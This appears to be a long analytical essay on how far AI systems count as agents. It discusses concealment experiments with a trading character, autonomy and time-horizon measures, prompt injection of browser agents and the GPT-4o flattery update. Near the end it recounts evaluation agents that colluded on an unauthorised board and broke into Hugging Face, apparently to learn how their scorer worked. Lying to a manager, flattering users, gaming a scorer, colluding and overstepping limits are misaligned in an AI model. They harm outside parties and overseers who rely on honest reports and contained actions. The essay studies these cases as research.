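Deception looks like better evidence of agency, because a deceiver seems to choose words for their effect on someone else. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager who receives an inside tip. It traded on the tip and then hid this from its boss, though nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario to find out what causes the concealment. He asked the trading character, Alpha, whether it had received non-public information, and measured how strongly each model he tested favoured a false "No" before any token was sampled.

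The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Alpha's manager did not already know about it than when the manager did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Depending on the wording of the question, the difference ranged from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 in Qwen. This supports the premise that models can favour an answer because it would mislead someone.

Shkolnikov next tested whether the character's goal explained the concealment by telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. If the models were following that objective, stating it should have increased concealment when concealment protected the gains and reduced it when concealment forfeited them. In Gemma, under one wording, stating the objective raised concealment by 12 points in the first case and by 3 in the second. In Qwen, the figures were 9 and 4. The models may instead have associated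 profit-seeking traders with secrecy. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below standard.

He then gave the character and the model playing it separate objectives. In the prompt, he wrote that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the model would get its own score. Both objectives affected the answers, but the model's score had the larger effect: about 6 points versus 1 in Gemma, and 11 versus 3 in Qwen. This result, also exploratory, fits neither a pure actor who cares only about the character's success nor an assistant who ignores it, and both objectives still came from the prompt.

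In the last experiment, some prompts gave Alpha only a motive to conceal the tip, and others also told it how. Including these instructions raised concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The motive alone was therefore far from enough to produce the same strategy, though this doesn't show that the models could never work out a strategy themselves.

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and he knows of no experiment on deception that establishes agency in this sense. The objective might come from an instruction in the prompt, from training, or from the tool loop that keeps the model working. Engineers can check for the instruction or the loop by removing it and seeing whether the objective persists. But Shkolnikov warns that a model without the loop may keep going only because it hasn't yet produced the token that ends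 its output.

No experiment of this kind can separate a trained objective from one that is the model's own, because everything in the weights came from training. As with DQN's trained goal, an outside origin can't be enough to disqualify an objective, since Shkolnikov is willing to say that bacteria have objectives. He also distinguishes bacteria by their lasting internal state, which their surroundings don't fully determine. A model in a tool loop has a lasting state too, but much of it is in a prompt and files that other people and programs can rewrite.

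## How close deployed AI systems come to full agency

Dung's profiles showed that a system can score high on one part of agency and low on another, and the AI products in use in late 2026 are just as uneven. A product may finish a day's worth of programming without help but retain no memory of it the next day. Researchers who profile commercial systems mostly record what a product can do and how closely people supervise it, and leave open whether its goals are its own.

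### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and drew four properties from them, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 1 a system carries out a single automated task, at level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.
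- Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity runs from one goal pursued directly (level 1) to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order (level 4). At level 5 the system also generates goals of its own.
- Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to everything that people can do with their minds.

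They then profiled four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system's efficacy level depends on the size of its impact and the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment can usually be reset. A mediated environment connects to the outside world only through people, who read the system's output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the system moves objects itself. An intermediate impact counts as level 2 in a simulated environment, level 3 in a mediated one and level 4 in a physical one.

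A coding agent doesn't fit well into any of these environments. It can delete a company's customer records without anyone acting on its advice or any object moving, and the loss is real and may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude with tools as mostly mediated, with some ability to act directly through other software. An agent that can change important computer systems on its own probably belongs higher than level 3.

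They also suggest measuring impact by empowerment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The stakes would still have to be judged separately, because a choice among eight commands carries 3 bits whether the commands sort photographs or move money.

### What products do without supervision

The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, uses similar criteria to decide which products to include. A product qualifies only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general request without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer and adapt to new tasks. The index includes 30 of the 95 candidates considered: twelve chat products with tools, five browser agents, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Casper and colleagues listed 67 systems a year earlier under broader rules, so the smaller number doesn't mean that agents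 became rarer.

The index grades autonomy by the role left to the user. At L1 the user directs every step, at L2 the user and the system plan and work together, and at L5 the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly range from L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works at L4 or L5, and the user can't easily step in between making a request and Comet finishing it. HubSpot's business platform, Breeze, is at L1 to L3 while a customer sets up an agent, but the finished agent can run at L5, where a database change starts it without anyone's involvement.

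Almost all thirty products use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Much of the difference in their autonomy must therefore come from the software around the model and from what the company lets the product do without asking. ChatGPT Agent, for example, asks the user before it completes a purchase. Removing that step would raise its autonomy without changing the model's weights.

A high level doesn't imply much initiative, either. A Breeze agent that starts whenever a customer's record changes shows about as much initiative as a thermostat, however complicated its next steps are. A high level also doesn't imply that people have good control over the product. Twenty of the thirty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that act on their own have none documented.

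Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test how the products behave. Only four developers sent substantive comments, and the entries stop at 31 December 2025.

Newer products go further in dividing up work. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, an article in One Useful Thing, a newsletter about working with AI, describes Claude Projects running Anthropic's model Opus 5.5. The user talks to one "orchestrator" agent, which starts other agents, gives them instructions and reports back. The system did the research, charts and layout for the article in minutes from a couple of sentences, work the author estimates would take a person hours. It also noticed that the author had miscounted the months in the planned title. But the author asked for many versions and chose among them, so a human still made the final judgement about quality.

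### How long a task can be

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose task length, compared with the time people need, as a rough measure of goal complexity. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures this as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, records which tasks the model completes, and fits a curve. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

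P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reached a horizon of about 16 hours, a figure Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. At 80% success, its horizon was only about 4 hours on the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These two numbers fit the formula with β = 1, so we can work out what stricter standards would imply.

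| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and Marcus objects that there are no data for success rates this high. He argues that a 50% standard does not measure reliability, which has been the main weakness of generative AI. The average also does not show whether a model that succeeds half of the time is erratic on every task of that length, or always completes some kinds of task and never others. A user could plan around the second problem much more easily.

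The horizon measures how much human work fits into one request, not how long the model runs. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish in minutes, as the orchestrator did, or take longer than a person would. The horizon is therefore at best indirect evidence of how long an agent can keep to a goal.

The length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown fast. One Useful Thing counts eight doublings from the release of GPT-4 to the end of the original measure, which takes a four-minute task to 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. After that, the test ran out of difficult tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, so they could not show where a much stronger model begins to fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee,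 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, an increase that would take about 15 months at one doubling every four months.

Equal proportional increases in task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take to complete a task. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measuring progress by how many times the horizon has doubled overstates early progress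 relative to later progress.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

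AI agents perform much worse in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks their own staff gave to agents. The agents had an 80% success rate on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

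Part of that gap comes from how Naam measures it. He extrapolates his benchmark figures from a general capability index rather than using horizons that METR measured. METR's times also come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert on a particular program can be up to ten times faster, as he acknowledges. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave a large gap, three- or fourfold, which probably reflects the difference between a self-contained test and a job that depends on things nobody wrote down. Estimates of how much work an agent can do alone range from minutes to the 17 weeks or more that One Useful Thing attributes to other studies, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

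### Response to feedback within a task

A system that completes a long programming task has usually run its code, read the errors and tried again, which is in-context adaptation. A high success rate is only indirect evidence of adaptation, because a very capable system might write the program correctly the first time. An experimenter could check for adaptation by repeating the tasks with the test results withheld or falsified. If the system did just as well, its success would depend little on feedback.

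Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger models, though he doesn't measure this. If he is right, that supports treating the model and its tool loop together as the candidate agent, since the loop supplies the results that the model responds to.

Responding to feedback can also take an agent away from its goal. Comet reads web pages to carry out a user's request, and security researchers found in 2025 that it could mistake malicious text on a page for a command. Staufer and colleagues list this weakness, called prompt injection, for two of the five browser agents. An agent that obeys such text has plenty of plasticity, but it is no longer doing what the user asked. It needs to distinguish the user's instructions from everything else in the prompt as much as it needs to react quickly.

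### Memory across sessions

Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares leading models to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what the previous ones left behind, but does a limited amount of work before another takes over. The comparison works well for a coding agent that begins each session by reading the project's files. Those files might include a note from an earlier session warning that a certain test fails on Mondays. The model can use the warning, but it has no other record of the session that discovered the problem.

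Chatbots can keep notes too. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that an AI agent's goals are shaped by its training, its prompts and its accumulated memories. Two copies of one model could therefore develop different goals if their memories differed. This gives agents with memory something like the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. It is unclear how much of a history agents build up over months, and time horizons don't measure this, because the model attempts each task separately.

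### Changes to the weights after release

A company can freeze a particular version of a model while changing which version people get. Anthropic's developer documentation has stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change, so a programmer who names such a version in her code gets the same weights until Anthropic retires it. By contrast, companies replace the models behind consumer products such as ChatGPT, sometimes without changing the name, and they don't publish a full record of the changes. Outside dated versions, the claim that weights are frozen is therefore partly an assumption.

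At least one widely used product has learned from its users almost continuously. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a September 2025 post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company described training the model behind Tab on whether people accept its suggestions. Distributing a new version and collecting enough responses to train the next one took an hour and a half to two hours.

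The post illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Here the weights do respond to what the outputs bring about, within hours and in real use. The company still runs the training, and each version stays fixed while people use it. Tab is also a long way from a coding agent that works through a task alone. On independence it scores low, although its weights adapt faster than those of far more autonomous products.

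The best-known case of training on approval is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

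Ratings had helped shape the model's weights, and users' approval then influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The update combined several changes that had looked good individually, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. OpenAI also reported that saved memories made the problem worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so in general.

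In Ashby's terms, OpenAI supplied the slow loop. GPT-4o itself did nothing to protect the flattering version or to bring back the old one.

Models now also contribute to the weights of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

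Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI systems control their own revision, because Anthropic removed, before publication, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. A model that helps an engineer build the next model influences future weights, but it does not yet control its own revision.

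### The attack on Hugging Face

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not selling them as a product, and customers' agents usually work under different restrictions.

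OpenAI had set the evaluation but had not asked for an attack on another company. METR published its own investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

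If METR is right, the agents carried out the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could score well. They pursued that knowledge through several steps and past the limits set for them, which suggests a goal complexity of at least 4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The attack doesn't establish level 5, because working out how to do well in an assigned test is a subgoal of a task somebody else set. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that OpenAI set the standard for success, though this made little difference to Hugging Face.

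So many agents may also have joined because language models tend to continue the text they are given. Once a board was full of messages about an attack, taking part may have been the likeliest next step for a new reader, whatever its goals. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and tell some of the agents exactly how the scorer works. Those agents should no longer join if the attack was a way to get that information, but they should still join if they were following the others. This experiment would apply the test from *Discovering Agents* to a group, and it would give stronger evidence than the reasons the agents wrote down.

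The incident also raises the question of how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the household's network ends up using a defence contractor's. The assistant and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the other companies' models could be further agents or parts of the same one. Arbel and colleagues propose to count each stable unit with coherent goals as one agent, since those are the units that a penalty could deter. Their legal solution is a kind of corporation that AI systems would run and people would own.

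By that standard, the 1,200 agents are a doubtful case. The messages and the joint attack are evidence that those who took part shared an aim. But about 500 did not join, and the totals alone don't show whether they had other aims, had never read the plan or had already finished. The 1,200 may still count as one agent if the 500 were assigned to stay out.

### Work that still needs people

Other evidence from 2026 shows agents depending heavily on people. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and directed the work. *Help Net Security* reported that month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks measures how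 well people and agents perform together, more than how well the agents would perform alone.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who knew the problems well, rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of rival answers to their own questions. Still, the result distinguishes carrying out a long piece of work from judging what would make it worth doing, two abilities that a time horizon on software tasks combines.

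METR's November update also supports this. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America connects these results to how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

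These failures don't count against agency on most accounts, which include bacteria and people who couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either. But they are evidence against the higher levels of goal complexity and generality, which require a system to interpret loosely specified aims and work well in most fields of human thought. They may also explain why the agents in July looked so purposeful, since a scoring program, even a hidden one, gives an agent a definite target. Everitt and colleagues had found in 2025 that models differ in how fully they use their abilities to pursue such a target.

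### Four kinds of system compared

The table applies these measures to the weather-forecasting model, a typical chatbot, a coding agent in a tool loop, and a long-running group of agents like the one in the July incident. The numbered levels follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions. The chatbot's levels are the 2025 ratings of ChatGPT-3.5, which current chatbots probably exceed. The other levels are estimates.

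| Property | Forecasting model | Chatbot | Coding agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 to 4, depending on what it may do without approval | 4 or more in practice, though OpenAI had not authorised it |
| Efficacy | 0 if nobody uses the forecasts, otherwise through people | 2, through people | 3 or more, directly on computers | Broke into another company's systems |
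| Goal complexity | 0 | 3 | 4 | At least 4 if METR's reading is right |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 3, weaker where success is hard to check | Unknown outside hacking tasks |
| Length of independent work | One forecast | One reply, or a short series of actions | Hours on software tests at 50% success, minutes on real tasks at 80% | At least three days as a group, unknown for each agent |
| Response to feedback within a task | None | To the user's replies | To test results, errors and the user | To results and to one another's messages |
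| Memory across sessions | None | Saved notes in some products | Project files and saved notes | A shared board during the incident, unknown afterwards |
| Change of weights after release | Only if the operators retrain it | Fixed for dated versions, and companies replace versions | Usually fixed within a version, unknown for some products | Unknown |
| A single, stable goal | None | Unknown beyond the conversation | The user's task, unless other text diverts it | Unknown, since about 500 of 1,200 did not join |
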